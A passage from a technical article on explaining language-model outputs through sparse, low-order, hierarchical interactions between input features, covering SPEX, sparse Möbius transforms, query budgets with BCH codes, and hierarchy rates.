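| 16–31 | 209 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| 64–127 | 118 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| 256–511 | 100 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

Interactions are least sparse in the shortest reviews (8 to 11 words), where SPEX found an average of 37% of all possible coefficients to be nonzero. These results are also the most reliable, because the standard budget of about 16,000 queries exceeds the 2,048 possible masks of an 11-word review. Most of the 370 nonzero coefficients are probably tiny, though. An 11-word review has only 66 single words and pairs, and surrogates that used only single words and pairs reached an average R² of 0.96 on these reviews.

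The count falls to 82 as the reviews get longer, probably because SPEX misses more interactions. It would be strange if a model used fewer interactions to read a longer text, and the budget rises only to about 43,000 queries while each additional word doubles the number of possible sets. Butler and colleagues later ran SPEX on reviews of 256 to 512 words, adding masks until R² exceeded 0.9. In the table, reviews of about that length reach only 0.76, so SPEX could have found some of the missing coefficients with more masks. The unexplained variance could come from a few large coefficients that SPEX missed or from many thousands of tiny ones.

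The last row is still good evidence that a few coefficients account for much of the output. For a review of more than 1,000 words, a surrogate with 82 coefficients predicts the output better than a surrogate with a weight for every word.

The evidence from question answering is weaker. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, Kang and colleagues found between 73 and 108 coefficients per HotpotQA question, with R² between 0.57 and 0.87. On DROP, whose questions require counting or arithmetic on a paragraph, they found between 36 and 77, with R² between 0.48 and 0.67. The surrogates with the lowest R² miss about half of the variance, so their sparsity can't establish that the model is sparse.

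Butler and colleagues provide another estimate using ProxySPEX, which fits boosted decision trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and then computes the trees' Fourier coefficients. Keeping only about 200 coefficients left R² almost unchanged, both for reviews of 256 to 512 words and for captioned images with 60 to 85 features. But the coefficients describe the language model only indirectly, through the trees. They omit interactions too weak for the trees to learn from the available masks, so a model with thousands of weak interactions might give the same result.

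The counts from these two lines of research are not comparable, because an AND effect of order d is one Möbius coefficient but 2ᵈ Fourier coefficients. For example, six AND effects on five features each, with no features shared between effects, would produce 187 Fourier coefficients, close to the number that Butler and colleagues needed.

### How much of the output comes from small sets

The evidence for low order is more consistent. Raising the maximum order of Faith-Banzhaf, the best-fitting index, one step at a time shows roughly how much of the variance each order contributes. Kang and colleagues report these averages:

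| Input | Order 1 only | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 16–31 words | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.98 | – |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 | – |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | – | – |

(A dash means the index could not be computed.) Single words and pairs explain nearly all the variance for short reviews. For HotpotQA, triples and sets of four still add a good deal, as expected for questions that combine facts from several sentences. These are fits to sampled masks, so some of the variance they miss is due to estimation error rather than larger interactions.

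Ren and colleagues also found that the Möbius coefficients of large sets were usually close to zero. But a function with only low-order interactions can still have many of them. A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs of words, and every pair could interact even if no larger set did.

### Why a trained model might be sparse

Ren and colleagues offer a proof that sparsity follows from the way a model responds to masking. Let a(m) be the average of f(S) − f(∅) over all masks that keep exactly m features, where f(∅) is the output on the fully masked input. They assume that:

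- no set of more than M features has a nonzero Möbius coefficient;
- a(m) never falls as m increases, so the model becomes more confident on average as it sees more of the input;
- for some constant p, a(m′) ≥ (m′/m)ᵖ · a(m) whenever m′ is smaller than m, so confidence does not collapse when features disappear. With p = 1, hiding half of the features leaves at least half of the average effect.

A random mask that keeps m features includes all members of a given set of k with probability C(m, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n. The average output therefore depends only on the total A(k) of all the Möbius coefficients of order k:

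a(m) = Σ [ C(m, k) / C(n, k) ] · A(k), for k from 1 to M

The second and third assumptions keep every a(m) between 0 and nᵖ · a(1). From this, Ren and colleagues show that each total A(k) grows at most like n^(p + δ), where δ is a correction term. To get from a total to a count, let η(k) be A(k) divided by the sum of the absolute values of the same coefficients. The number of coefficients of order k with magnitude at least τ is then at most

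|A(k)| / (τ · |η(k)|)

If p is 1.5 and we ignore the correction δ, going from 10 features to 100 multiplies the growth term n^(p + δ) by about 32, while it multiplies the number of possible triples by about 1,350.

The argument for sparsity is weaker when η is close to zero, because the bound then allows many more interactions. η can be this small because the assumptions restrict only averages, in which large positive and negative coefficients can cancel out. Ren and colleagues reply that the bound stays far below the number of possible sets unless η is exponentially small. But Lou and colleagues found such cancellation in language models. When they compared pairs of models, the interactions present in only one of the two largely offset each other.

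The experiments on the 1,000 sentences support the assumptions reasonably well. Between 85% and 90% of the sentences met the second assumption, depending on the model, and p was around 0.9 to 1.5. The computed bounds averaged between 184 and 293 interactions, several times the actual counts. Sentences that violated the second assumption had somewhat more interactions but were still sparse, so the theorem cannot fully explain the sparsity. The first assumption was hardly tested, because with n = 10 and M = 9 it excludes only the set of all ten words. The main prediction is about growth with n, and it could not be tested because n was fixed. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that p is not guaranteed to be small for every network.

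They list cases in which sparsity fails, including random noise in the outputs, periodic functions and deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Sparsity also fails for an OR over many features, which is one reason for adding OR interactions, but the theorem covers only ANDs. Chen and colleagues extend it to ORs by swapping kept and masked features, but *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) notes that sparsity has not been proven for ANDs and ORs together. Lou and colleagues nevertheless cite the theorem as if it covered both together.

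A different argument, specific to transformers, the type of network behind most language models, concerns low order. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, study sensitivity, which is how strongly a function reacts to changes in single input bits. If sensitivity means the average squared change in the output when one feature is switched on or off, added up over all features, it has a simple Fourier form:

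sensitivity = 4 · Σ |T| · F(T)²

Larger sets count for more in the sensitivity, so for a given variance, low sensitivity means low average order. In the example of "never" and "fails", the sensitivity is 15. Dividing it by four times the variance gives an average order of 1.7, with each coefficient weighted by its share of the variance. The same average for the shortest movie reviews is about 1.2, based on the figures in the table.

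Hahn and Rofin show that transformers can represent highly sensitive functions, but that the parameter settings that do so are isolated. When the input is long enough, tiny changes to these settings tend to produce a very different function with much lower sensitivity, so training is unlikely to find and keep them. Earlier theory limited how much any single bit could influence a transformer, which wrongly implied that transformers should have difficulty even reporting the first bit of a string. Transformers learn that function well, and its sensitivity is low because it depends on only one bit.

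Ren and colleagues attribute sparsity to the task and explicitly not to the architecture, whereas Hahn and Rofin point out that older recurrent networks do not share transformers' difficulty with sensitive functions. Both could be right, since few language tasks resemble counting and transformers would struggle with those that do. Hahn and Rofin's argument applies only indirectly to masking, though, because it is about changing bits in an input rather than replacing words with a placeholder. It also doesn't explain why there would be few small interactions.

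### Are these interactions the model's own concepts?

Zhang's group draws a stronger conclusion from sparsity, describing the salient interactions as "primitive inference patterns" that the network itself encodes and, in some papers, as symbolic concepts. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (Li and Zhang, 2023) supports this with evidence that the same interactions recur across inputs of the same category. For example, in a network that recognizes 3D shapes, a motorbike's light and front wheel usually had a positive joint effect.

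A good fit alone does not show that a network uses sparse interactions in its internal computation. The calculation uses only inputs and outputs, so two networks that compute the same function by different internal steps would have identical interactions. When both ANDs and ORs are available, different descriptions can also fit equally well. The penalty favors the sparsest one, which need not match the network's internal computation.

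A further difficulty is that salient interactions can be unstable. Qin and colleagues compared them before and after trivial changes to prompts, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". In their case studies, the effects of 60% to 80% of the salient interactions changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half, even when the model's answer stayed the same. In one question, the effect of "lay" and "eggs" barely changed (from 0.62 to 0.61), but that of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06.

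Qin and colleagues interpret this as hidden instability in the models' reasoning. But the measurement could equally be the cause, because the Möbius coefficients of large sets amplify small differences in the outputs. Qin and colleagues found that interactions among many words were the least stable, which both explanations predict. Either way, most of the salient interactions for a single prompt are too fragile to treat as fixed concepts.

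Ren and colleagues answer part of the objection by setting aside what a concept is in the cognitive sense and asking only whether a small set of patterns can account for the outputs on masked inputs. They also argue that interactions must recur across inputs, since otherwise the network would need an enormous number of them in total. This does not follow from their theorem, which limits the number of interactions for each input but not the total. Their conclusion is more cautious. They write that it is hard to call interactions the ultimate explanation of a network, and they list telling memorization from logical reasoning among the unsolved problems.

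## How does sparsity reduce the number of model queries?

Suppose that only 100 of the 79,375,496 sets of up to five features among 100 (counting the empty set) have large coefficients. An algorithm then has to find both those sets and their coefficients. A central result of compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, is that roughly K · log(N/K) measurements are enough to recover K nonzero numbers hidden among N, provided each measurement mixes the unknowns in a suitable way. A simple count leads to the same formula. There are at least (N/K)ᴷ ways to choose which K numbers are nonzero, and identifying the right one takes at least K · log₂(N/K) yes-or-no answers. For N = 79 million and K = 100, that is about 2,000, so an algorithm could in principle need thousands of queries instead of millions.

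Random masks are suitable for measuring Fourier coefficients because every coefficient contributes to every output, with a plus or minus sign. Butler and colleagues use the same reasoning to set query budgets. If the number of important coefficients grows in proportion to n, and there are about nᵈ possible sets, the budget should grow in proportion to n · log n. They call this a heuristic because the theorems do not apply directly.

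LASSO is a standard way to recover the nonzero numbers, and it works well when there are few candidates. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that a Llama model relies on to solve arithmetic word problems. It used 300 evaluations to search all 1,024 heads, but it scored each head separately, so there were only 1,024 unknowns. Pairs of 100 features are also manageable, with 5,051 unknowns including single features and the constant. Kang and colleagues suggest running LASSO directly in such cases. But for sets of up to five of the 100 features, a regression on 5,000 masks would need a table with 5,000 rows and 79 million columns, or about 400 billion entries.

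Compressed sensing therefore reduces the number of queries but still requires the enumeration. Avoiding it requires masks designed to make the members of an important set identifiable from the outputs.

### The sparse Möbius method

In *Learning to Understand*, Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) designed such masks for Möbius coefficients, which measure AND effects. Their algorithm, the Sparse Möbius Transform, masks whole blocks of features at a time. It runs the model on all 2ᵇ combinations of masked and unmasked blocks, where b is the number of blocks. It then treats each block as a single feature and takes the Möbius transform of the outputs.

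The result is 2ᵇ numbers, or bins, one for each selection of blocks. A bin contains the sum of the Möbius coefficients of all sets that have members in exactly the selected blocks. This merging is called aliasing. If only one nonzero coefficient falls into a bin, the bin's value is that coefficient, but the members of its set are still unknown. To find them, the algorithm repeats the runs with one more feature masked throughout. An AND effect disappears when any of its members is missing, so the bin's value drops to zero if the feature belongs to the set and otherwise stays the same. A change to any other value means the bin contains more than one nonzero coefficient.

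Checking n features one at a time takes n tests, but group testing takes fewer. The method began when Robert Dorfman observed that pooling blood samples from many soldiers reduced the number of syphilis tests needed. Masking many features together tests whether any of them belong to the set being sought, and about t · log n such tests identify a set of at most t features.

Some bins will contain several coefficients, so the algorithm repeats the whole procedure with three different choices of blocks. A coefficient that shares a bin under one choice may be alone under another. Once its value is known, the algorithm subtracts it from its other bins, which can leave a single coefficient in one of them that the algorithm can then identify. This process is called peeling. The total number of queries is on the order of K · t · log n, or K · n for sets of any size. In simulations with 1,000 features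 and 100 nonzero coefficients, roughly 100,000 of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible masks were enough for perfect recovery.

Random masks would not have worked here. Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* by comparing a set of features with the same set plus one extra feature. The AND patterns of the two sets differ only on masks that keep the whole smaller set and drop the extra feature. Such masks are rare if masks keep most features, because both patterns are then nearly always present, and also if masks keep few features, because both are then nearly always absent. For the two patterns to be distinct enough for the standard theorems, masks must keep each feature with a probability of at most about 0.16. At that probability, only about one mask in 1,800 separates a set of five features from one of its subsets of four, and each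 further feature makes such masks about six times rarer.

The Sparse Möbius Transform is the algorithm that failed in practice because of noise. The theory behind its version for noisy data assumes that the error has the same typical size in every bin. But if the errors in a model's outputs are independent, the error in a bin grows with the number of blocks in it. With eight blocks, it is 16 times the error in a single output.

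The guarantee also assumes that the nonzero coefficients belong to randomly chosen sets. In 2024 Kang and colleagues acknowledged that this may not hold for language, where words with a strong pairwise interaction are also likely to appear together in important triples.

### Sorting Fourier coefficients into bins

SPEX also sorts coefficients into bins, identifies those that are alone in their bins and peels off the rest, but it works with Fourier coefficients. Before this approach was used on language models, *A Fast Hadamard Transform for Signals with Sub-linear Sparsity* (2013) combined aliasing with peeling for the Hadamard transform, another name for the Fourier transform of functions with on/off inputs. *SPRIGHT* (2015) made the approach more robust to noise. Kang and colleagues derived SPEX from SPRIGHT, although they report that the original algorithm failed on every problem in their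 paper.

An invented example with four features shows how the bins work. Write a mask as four digits, where the digit mᵢ is 1 if the mask keeps feature i and 0 if it does not, and let the model's output be

f = 2 · (−1)^m₁ + (−1)^(m₂ + m₃)

This function has two nonzero Fourier coefficients, 2 for the set {1} and 1 for the set {2, 3}. The task is to recover both sets and their coefficients from the outputs alone.

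Start from the fully masked input and define two switches. Switch A flips features 1 and 4, and switch B flips features 2 and 4, where flipping a feature means keeping it if it was masked and masking it if it was kept. Two switches allow four masks:

| Switches on | Mask | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0000 | 3 |
| A | 1001 | −1 |
| B | 0101 | 1 |
| A and B | 1100 | −3 |

With both switches on, feature 4 flips twice and ends up masked again. The four outputs are now a function of two switches, and this function has a small Fourier transform of its own:

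- bin "none": (3 − 1 + 1 − 3) / 4 = 0
- bin A: (3 + 1 + 1 + 3) / 4 = 2
- bin B: (3 − 1 − 1 + 3) / 4 = 1
- bin AB: (3 + 1 − 1 − 3) / 4 = 0

The two coefficients have landed in separate bins. A parity pattern changes sign when a switch flips an odd number of its features, and keeps its sign when the number is even. Each set therefore goes into the bin named after the switches that flip an odd number of its members:

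U(j) = Σ F(T), over all sets T for which j consists of exactly those switches

Switch A flips the only member of {1}, and switch B flips one of the two members of {2, 3}. But each bin collects four of the 16 possible sets. Bin A collects {1}, {1, 3}, {2, 4} and {2, 3, 4}, so its value of 2 could belong to any of them.

### Using shifts to identify the sets

We can find out which set is responsible by flipping one feature in all four masks and repeating the runs. This is called a shift. Flipping feature 1 gives the masks 1000, 0001, 1101 and 0100, with outputs −1, 3, −3 and 1. Bin A is now −2 and bin B is still 1. A shift reverses the sign of a coefficient if the flipped feature belongs to its set, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

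| Feature flipped | Bin A | Bin B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |

The sign changes identify the sets as {1} and {2, 3}. Nothing in this procedure required listing the possible sets, which is the main advantage when there are 79 million of them. In such a small example, though, the procedure saves no queries. It takes 20 runs, while four features allow only 16 masks. (Several of the runs repeat the same mask, and only 12 masks are different.)

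### Separating coefficients that share a bin

If the example has a third coefficient, 0.5 for the set {2, 4}, it falls into bin A with {1}, and the bin's value becomes 2.5. Flipping only feature 1 changes the value to −1.5, and flipping only feature 2 changes it to 1.5. If the bin contained a single coefficient, a flip could only change the value's sign, so the change in size shows that the bin contains more than one.

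A different pair of switches can separate them. Let switch C flip feature 1 and switch D flip feature 2. The set {1} is then alone in bin C, while {2, 3} and {2, 4} share bin D, whose value is 1.5. The first pair of switches has already identified {2, 3}, with a coefficient of 1. Subtracting this coefficient from bin D leaves 0.5, and the remaining sign changes identify {2, 4}.

In a real model, each bin contains many coefficients. With 100 features and eight switches, each contains 2⁹², most of them small but not zero. SPEX therefore looks for bins in which one coefficient is much larger than the rest combined, and treats the rest as noise. In bin A above, the signs after each flip still match {1}, because 2 is larger than 0.5. Reversing the expected sign changes and averaging the five values gives 1.9, close to the true coefficient of 2.

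SPEX uses three groups of masks, each with its own randomly chosen switches, and every switch flips each feature with a probability of one half. The algorithm tries to decode a set from each bin in the three groups. It accepts the set only if the set belongs in that bin and the predicted signs closely match the observed values. A wrong set has a 1 in 256 chance of passing the first check. If several bins yield the same set, SPEX averages their estimates of the coefficient. It then subtracts the result from the set's bin in each group, tries those bins again, and repeats the process until it finds nothing new. This is a form of message passing. Revisiting the bins also allows the algorithm to correct early estimates that were slightly wrong. The final sets and coefficients make up the surrogate, from which any interaction index can be computed with the formulas given earlier.

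Averaging also reduces the noise in these bins. With eight switches, each bin is an average of 256 outputs, so independent errors shrink to a sixteenth of their original size.

### Fewer shifts with error-correcting codes

Flipping one feature at a time takes n shifts for n features, plus the unshifted runs. If a shift instead flips many features at once, a coefficient's sign reverses when an odd number of the features in its set are flipped, so each shift gives one bit of information about the set. There are 79,375,496 sets of up to five features among 100, and telling them apart takes at least 27 bits. This method therefore needs at least 27 shifts, compared with 100 when flipping one feature at a time.

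SPEX chooses the shifts with a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code. With such a code, the sender adds check bits to a message, each of which records whether a particular subset of the message's bits contains an odd number of ones. If transmission corrupts up to t bits, the receiver can identify and correct them.

In SPEX, the "message" is a string of n bits with a 1 for each member of the set. If each shift flips the features that go into one check bit, the signs in a bin are the check bits of this unknown string. SPEX passes these check bits to a standard decoder, with n zeros in place of the message. The true message differs from the zeros only at the members of the set, so the decoder finds the members by correcting these differences as if they were transmission errors.

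The method therefore relies on interactions being small. Kang and colleagues show that decoding succeeds whenever

(number of features in the set) + (number of wrong signs) ≤ t

All the experiments use t = 5, so a set of five can be decoded only if every sign is right, while a pair can be decoded with up to three wrong signs. The basic guarantee does not cover sets of six or more.

The sign of a value close to zero is unreliable, and rounding the value to plus or minus discards that uncertainty. SPEX therefore also uses soft decoding, which tries several of the most plausible sign patterns, starting with the most likely. This can recover some sets even when the number of errors exceeds the limit. Kang and colleagues note that their soft decoder is simple and that more efficient ones exist.

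### Counting the queries

With 100 features and t = 5, the code has 40 check bits. Together with the unshifted runs, that makes 41 versions of each mask. With eight switches there are 2⁸ = 256 masks in each group, so the number of queries is

3 groups × 256 masks × 41 shifts = 31,488

Flipping one feature at a time would take 3 × 256 × 101 = 77,568 queries. Butler and colleagues give a lower figure of about 20,000 queries for 100 features. It probably comes from the approximate formula C · 2ᵇ · t · log n, where C is the number of groups and b the number of switches. This formula gives about 25,500 with base-2 logarithms and about 17,700 with natural logarithms.

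At ten queries a second, 31,488 queries take about 52 minutes, compared with three months for the direct calculation. The number of queries rises slowly with prompt length, and it rises in steps because BCH codes come in fixed lengths. A code of length 127 with t = 5 has room for 92 features and 35 check bits, so a prompt with 93 features needs the next length, 255, and five more shifts.

These counts are upper limits because some masks can repeat. For prompts with 14 or fewer features, the counts exceed the number of possible masks, so running every mask takes fewer queries.

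The number of queries depends much more on the number of switches, b, than on the length of the prompt, because each additional switch doubles the number of masks. Fewer switches mean fewer queries but more collisions. The table shows this trade-off for 100 features. The third column assumes that 100 important coefficients fall into bins at random.

| Switches (b) | Queries | Important coefficients alone in at least one of their three bins | Most coefficients that peeling could recover in theory |
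|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,968 | 0.5% | 39 |
| 6 | 7,872 | 51% | 157 |
| 8 | 31,488 | 97% | 628 |

The last column follows from a theorem in *SPRIGHT*, which shows that peeling with three groups almost always succeeds if each group has at least 0.4073 bins per coefficient. The theorem applies to large numbers of coefficients at random locations and assumes that the algorithm always recognizes a bin with a single coefficient, so real limits are lower. Even the theoretical maximum of 628 coefficients covers only about 20 separate AND effects of five features each, because each effect becomes 32 Fourier coefficients.

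The remaining computation is small compared with running the model. It consists of a fast Fourier transform for each group and shift, and a decoding attempt for each bin. Kang and colleagues calculate that, for a fixed number of switches, this computation grows roughly like n · log n. All the masks are known in advance, so the queries can run in parallel.

### When the method can fail

SPEX is not guaranteed to find the most important interactions, and Kang and colleagues leave the theoretical analysis to future work. They prove that decoding succeeds in a bin with few enough wrong signs, but the proof doesn't establish how many bins of a real model meet this condition.

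SPEX can fail when the interactions are not sparse enough, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that 100 equally large coefficients account for 80% of the variance of a model's output and many tiny ones account for the rest. Random switches spread the tiny coefficients evenly over the bins. With 256 bins, a large coefficient is about 3.2 times the typical size of the interference from the tiny ones. If the interference behaves like random noise, nearly all of the 40 signs are correct. With 16 bins, the ratio falls to 0.8 and about eight signs are wrong, which is more than the code can correct, even before counting collisions between large coefficients.

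With 256 bins, the ratio is also 0.8 if the tiny coefficients account for 80% of the variance instead of 20%. SPEX could then miss all 100 large coefficients, even though each is still far larger than any tiny one. Adding switches would help, but every doubling of the bins doubles the number of queries.

In practice, coefficients differ in size, and the largest ones can dominate a bin even when there are few bins. This may be why Kang and colleagues found that SPEX often predicted outputs better than additive surrogates even with four switches. However, Butler and colleagues tested budgets of two to eight times n · log₂ n queries (about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 features) and found that SPEX could compete with LASSO only near the top of that range.

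Tens of thousands of queries may be acceptable for a small model such as DistilBERT, but Butler and colleagues call 20,000 prohibitively expensive for large models. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the number may be too high for many applications. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), an outside assessment, describes SPEX as highly transferable because it treats the model as a black box, but notes that it has been tested on only a handful of datasets.

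### Choosing masks along the way

SPEX chooses all of its masks before the first query, so it cannot use early results to choose later masks. If the first thousand queries show that half of the prompt is irrelevant, the remaining queries still test that half just as much. Kang and colleagues suggest that an adaptive algorithm, which would use each result to choose the next mask, could save queries.

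Erginbas and colleagues developed two adaptive algorithms for finding Möbius coefficients, each of which belongs to a set of features. The model's output on the full prompt is the sum of all the coefficients. Masking some of the features gives the sum for the sets that contain none of them, and subtracting that from the full sum gives the total for the sets that contain at least one. The algorithms discard any group of sets whose total is zero and split the other groups again by masking other features, until each remaining group contains only one set.

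If a model needs three particular sentences out of 100 to answer a question, masking a third of the prompt shows whether any of the three are in that part. Repeatedly halving the parts that contain them then locates all three in a few dozen queries.

The Fully-Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transform follows one branch of the search to its end before starting the next. It subtracts the coefficients it has already found, so each split takes only one query. It recovers s coefficients of order up to d with a number of queries on the order of

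s · d · log(n/d)

For 100 coefficients of order up to five among 100 features, this comes to about 2,200 queries, times a constant that the formula omits. Erginbas and colleagues also prove a lower bound, based on how much information a single output can contain. For these numbers, any deterministic algorithm needs at least 151 queries in the worst case. The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of s.

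Adaptive queries have to wait for one another, because each depends on earlier results. The Partially-Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transform reduces this waiting by fixing the sequence of tests in advance and processing all the branches together, so many queries can run at the same time. It needs about d times as many queries, but the number of rounds no longer depends on the number of coefficients.

Both algorithms have a proof of exact recovery, which SPEX lacks, and they do not require the important sets to be random, as the 2024 method does. They also represent an AND effect with a single coefficient. In the Fourier representation that SPEX uses, an AND of ten features becomes 1,024 coefficients, so large ANDs would be impractical for SPEX even without its limit on order.

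The proofs assume noiseless outputs, and Erginbas and colleagues list robustness to noise as an open problem. They tested the fully adaptive algorithm on digital circuits and metabolic networks, where an exact count is available, not on language models. With a language model, the totals for irrelevant sets would almost never be exactly zero, so the algorithm would need a threshold below which it could safely ignore a total.

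The proofs also assume that coefficients never cancel within a branch, and redundancy can violate this assumption. Suppose that either of two sentences is enough for the model to answer a question. Each sentence then has a Möbius coefficient of 1, and the pair has −1. Masking the first sentence leaves the output unchanged, so the total for all sets that contain it is 1 − 1 = 0, and the algorithm discards them. Only the second sentence's coefficient remains, so the algorithm wrongly predicts that the model would fail without that sentence.

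## Why are the interactions often hierarchical?

Sparsity limits how many sets of features have large coefficients, but not which ones. The guarantees for peeling and for the Sparse Möbius Transform assume that these sets are random. In real models, a set with a large coefficient usually has subsets with large coefficients too. Butler and colleagues call such interactions hierarchical. An algorithm that has found the important single words and pairs can use them to narrow its search for important triples.

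### Three measures of hierarchy

Butler and colleagues start from a list of the k sets with the largest Fourier coefficients, ignoring signs, and compute three rates:

- For the Direct Subset Rate, they take each set on the list, remove one of its features at a time, and count what share of the resulting sets are also on the list. The rate is the average share.
- The Staircase Rate is the share of listed sets that can grow from the empty set, one feature at a time, without leaving the list.
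- The Strong Hierarchy Rate is the share of listed sets whose subsets are all on the list.

Suppose that the four largest coefficients belong to the empty set, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}.

| Set | Direct Subset Rate | Staircase Rate | Strong Hierarchy Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty set | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {1} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {2} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {1, 3} | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 7/8 | 1 | 3/4 |

Removing one feature from {1, 3} leaves either {1} or {3}, and only {1} is on the list, so the pair scores 1/2 on the Direct Subset Rate. The pair passes the staircase test because it can be built by adding feature 3 to {1}, but it fails the strong test because {3} is missing. The empty set has no features to remove and scores 1 by convention.

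The Strong Hierarchy Rate is much stricter for large sets. A set of five features needs only one chain of five smaller sets to count as a staircase, but needs all 31 of its smaller subsets to count as strongly hierarchical.

### What the measurements found

Butler and colleagues took 20 samples from a sentiment task, with movie reviews of 256 to 512 words, and an image-captioning task, with 60 to 85 features (image patches and caption words) per captioned image. They ran SPEX on each input until R² exceeded 0.9, then computed the rates for various values of k. The Direct Subset Rate was consistently above 80%, and the Staircase Rate was close to 100%. The Strong Hierarchy Rate was lower and fell somewhat as k grew, but they still consider it strong support for hierarchy.

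SPEX was a good choice for this test because it decodes each set from its own bin and does not need to find the subsets first. Boosted trees, which ProxySPEX uses to exploit hierarchy, tend to produce the subsets automatically, so they would have made the test circular.

The models were DistilBERT and CLIP, neither of which generates text. Butler and colleagues also ran question-answering experiments with Llama models but did not measure hierarchy there.

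The rates are also easier to achieve than they look, because once the empty set is on the list, every one-feature set scores 1 on all three measures, whatever the model does. The empty set's coefficient is the average output, and it must have been on nearly every list, because otherwise no set could have passed the staircase test. Butler and colleagues report the rates for different values of k but not for different set sizes, so it is unclear how often pairs and triples pass.

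Suppose, for example, that the 100 largest coefficients belong to the empty set, 60 single features and 39 pairs, and that only one member of each pair is on the list as a single feature. The Direct Subset Rate is then 80.5% and the Staircase Rate is 100%. These rates are similar to the reported results, even though each pair is missing half of its direct subsets. The gap is clear only from the Strong Hierarchy Rate, which is 61%.

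Even random pairs would score fairly well. The table gives the average rates if the 39 pairs on this list were random, first for a 300-word review and then for an image and caption with 70 features.

| Rate with random pairs | 300 features | 70 features |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Subset Rate | 69% | 94% |
| Staircase Rate | 75% | 99% |
| Strong Hierarchy Rate | 63% | 90% |

For a review with such a list, the reported rates would be well above chance. For the image and caption, 60 of the 70 features are on the list, so almost any pair looks hierarchical. The real lists may have a different make-up, and Butler and colleagues give no baseline of this kind. The evidence for hierarchy is therefore better for reviews than for captions, but how much better is unclear.

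### Hierarchy from the Fourier transform itself

Some of the hierarchy may come from the mathematics alone. Let xᵢ be 1 if the mask keeps feature i and 0 if it does not. An AND effect of three features is the product x₁x₂x₃, which is 1 only when the mask keeps all three. The Fourier transform uses another code for the same choice, pᵢ = (−1)^xᵢ, which is −1 when the mask keeps the feature and +1 when it does not. The parity pattern of a set is the product of the pᵢ of its members. Since xᵢ = (1 − pᵢ) / 2,

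x₁x₂x₃ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) / 8

= (1 − p₁ − p₂ − p₃ + p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − p₁p₂p₃) / 8

Each of the eight subsets gets a coefficient of size 1/8. With d features, the size is 1/2ᵈ. If the list consists of these coefficients, all three hierarchy rates are 100%, even though no subset of the features has an AND effect of its own. An OR effect behaves almost the same way, since all its non-empty subsets get coefficients of equal size.

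A lone parity pattern does the opposite:

| Function of three features | Fourier coefficients | Möbius coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| AND | size 1/8 on all eight subsets | 1 on the triple, 0 elsewhere |
| Parity (XOR) | 1 on the triple, 0 elsewhere | 1, −2, 4 and −8 on sets of size 0, 1, 2 and 3 |

Whether a model's interactions look hierarchical can depend on the transform used to describe them. For example, the AND function is perfectly hierarchical under the Fourier transform and not at all under the Möbius transform, while parity is hierarchical only under the Möbius transform.

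When a model has several AND effects, each Fourier coefficient combines contributions from all the ANDs that include its set:

F(T) = (−1)^|T| · Σ m(S) / 2^|S|, over all sets S that contain T

Small sets belong to more ANDs than large sets do, so they tend to have larger coefficients. Butler and colleagues illustrate hierarchy with a diagram of two triples, {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5}, and all their pairs and single features. A model with just two AND effects, one on each triple, would produce exactly this diagram. If both effects have size 1, feature 3 has a coefficient of size 1/4 because it belongs to both triples, and every other non-empty set in the diagram has one of size 1/8.

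A high rate is thus weak evidence that small sets have effects apart from the larger sets they belong to. High rates for DistilBERT and CLIP do suggest, however, that their interactions rarely resemble those in a function that Butler and colleagues simulated. That function is sparse but has no hierarchy apart from chance overlaps, because it gives Fourier coefficients to ten random sets of five features and none to their subsets. An algorithm that searches for Fourier coefficients can use the hierarchy in DistilBERT and CLIP whatever its cause.

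The algebra does not guarantee perfect hierarchy, because contributions can cancel. In the example of "never" and "fails", the AND effect of 5 contributes −5/4 to the Fourier coefficient of "fails", and the word's own effect of −2 contributes +1, leaving −1/4. If the list included only coefficients of size 1/2 or more, it would contain the pair but not "fails". Negations may often break the hierarchy this way, because they reverse a word's usual effect.

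The decline of the Strong Hierarchy Rate as the list grows could have a similarly mundane cause. An AND of five features has 32 coefficients of equal size. If that size is near the cut-off, small errors determine which of the 32 are listed, and the largest set fails the strong test if even one of its subsets is missing. SPEX may also miss some of the subsets.

### The heredity principle in statistics

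A regression with interactions contains main effects, one for each variable, and products of variables. Many statisticians include a product only if the corresponding main effects are also in the model, a practice called heredity or marginality that long predates language models. *A lasso for hierarchical interactions* (Bien, Taylor and Tibshirani, 2012) distinguishes two versions. Strong hierarchy requires both main effects for an interaction between two variables, while weak hierarchy requires at least one.

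The documentation for the statistics program JMP (2026) extends the rules to three factors. Under strong heredity, an interaction of A, B and C requires all three main effects and all three pairs, while weak heredity requires only a sequence such as B and then BC. These conditions correspond closely to the Strong Hierarchy Rate and the Staircase Rate, but statisticians impose heredity on a model they are fitting, whereas Butler and colleagues measured how often it occurs.

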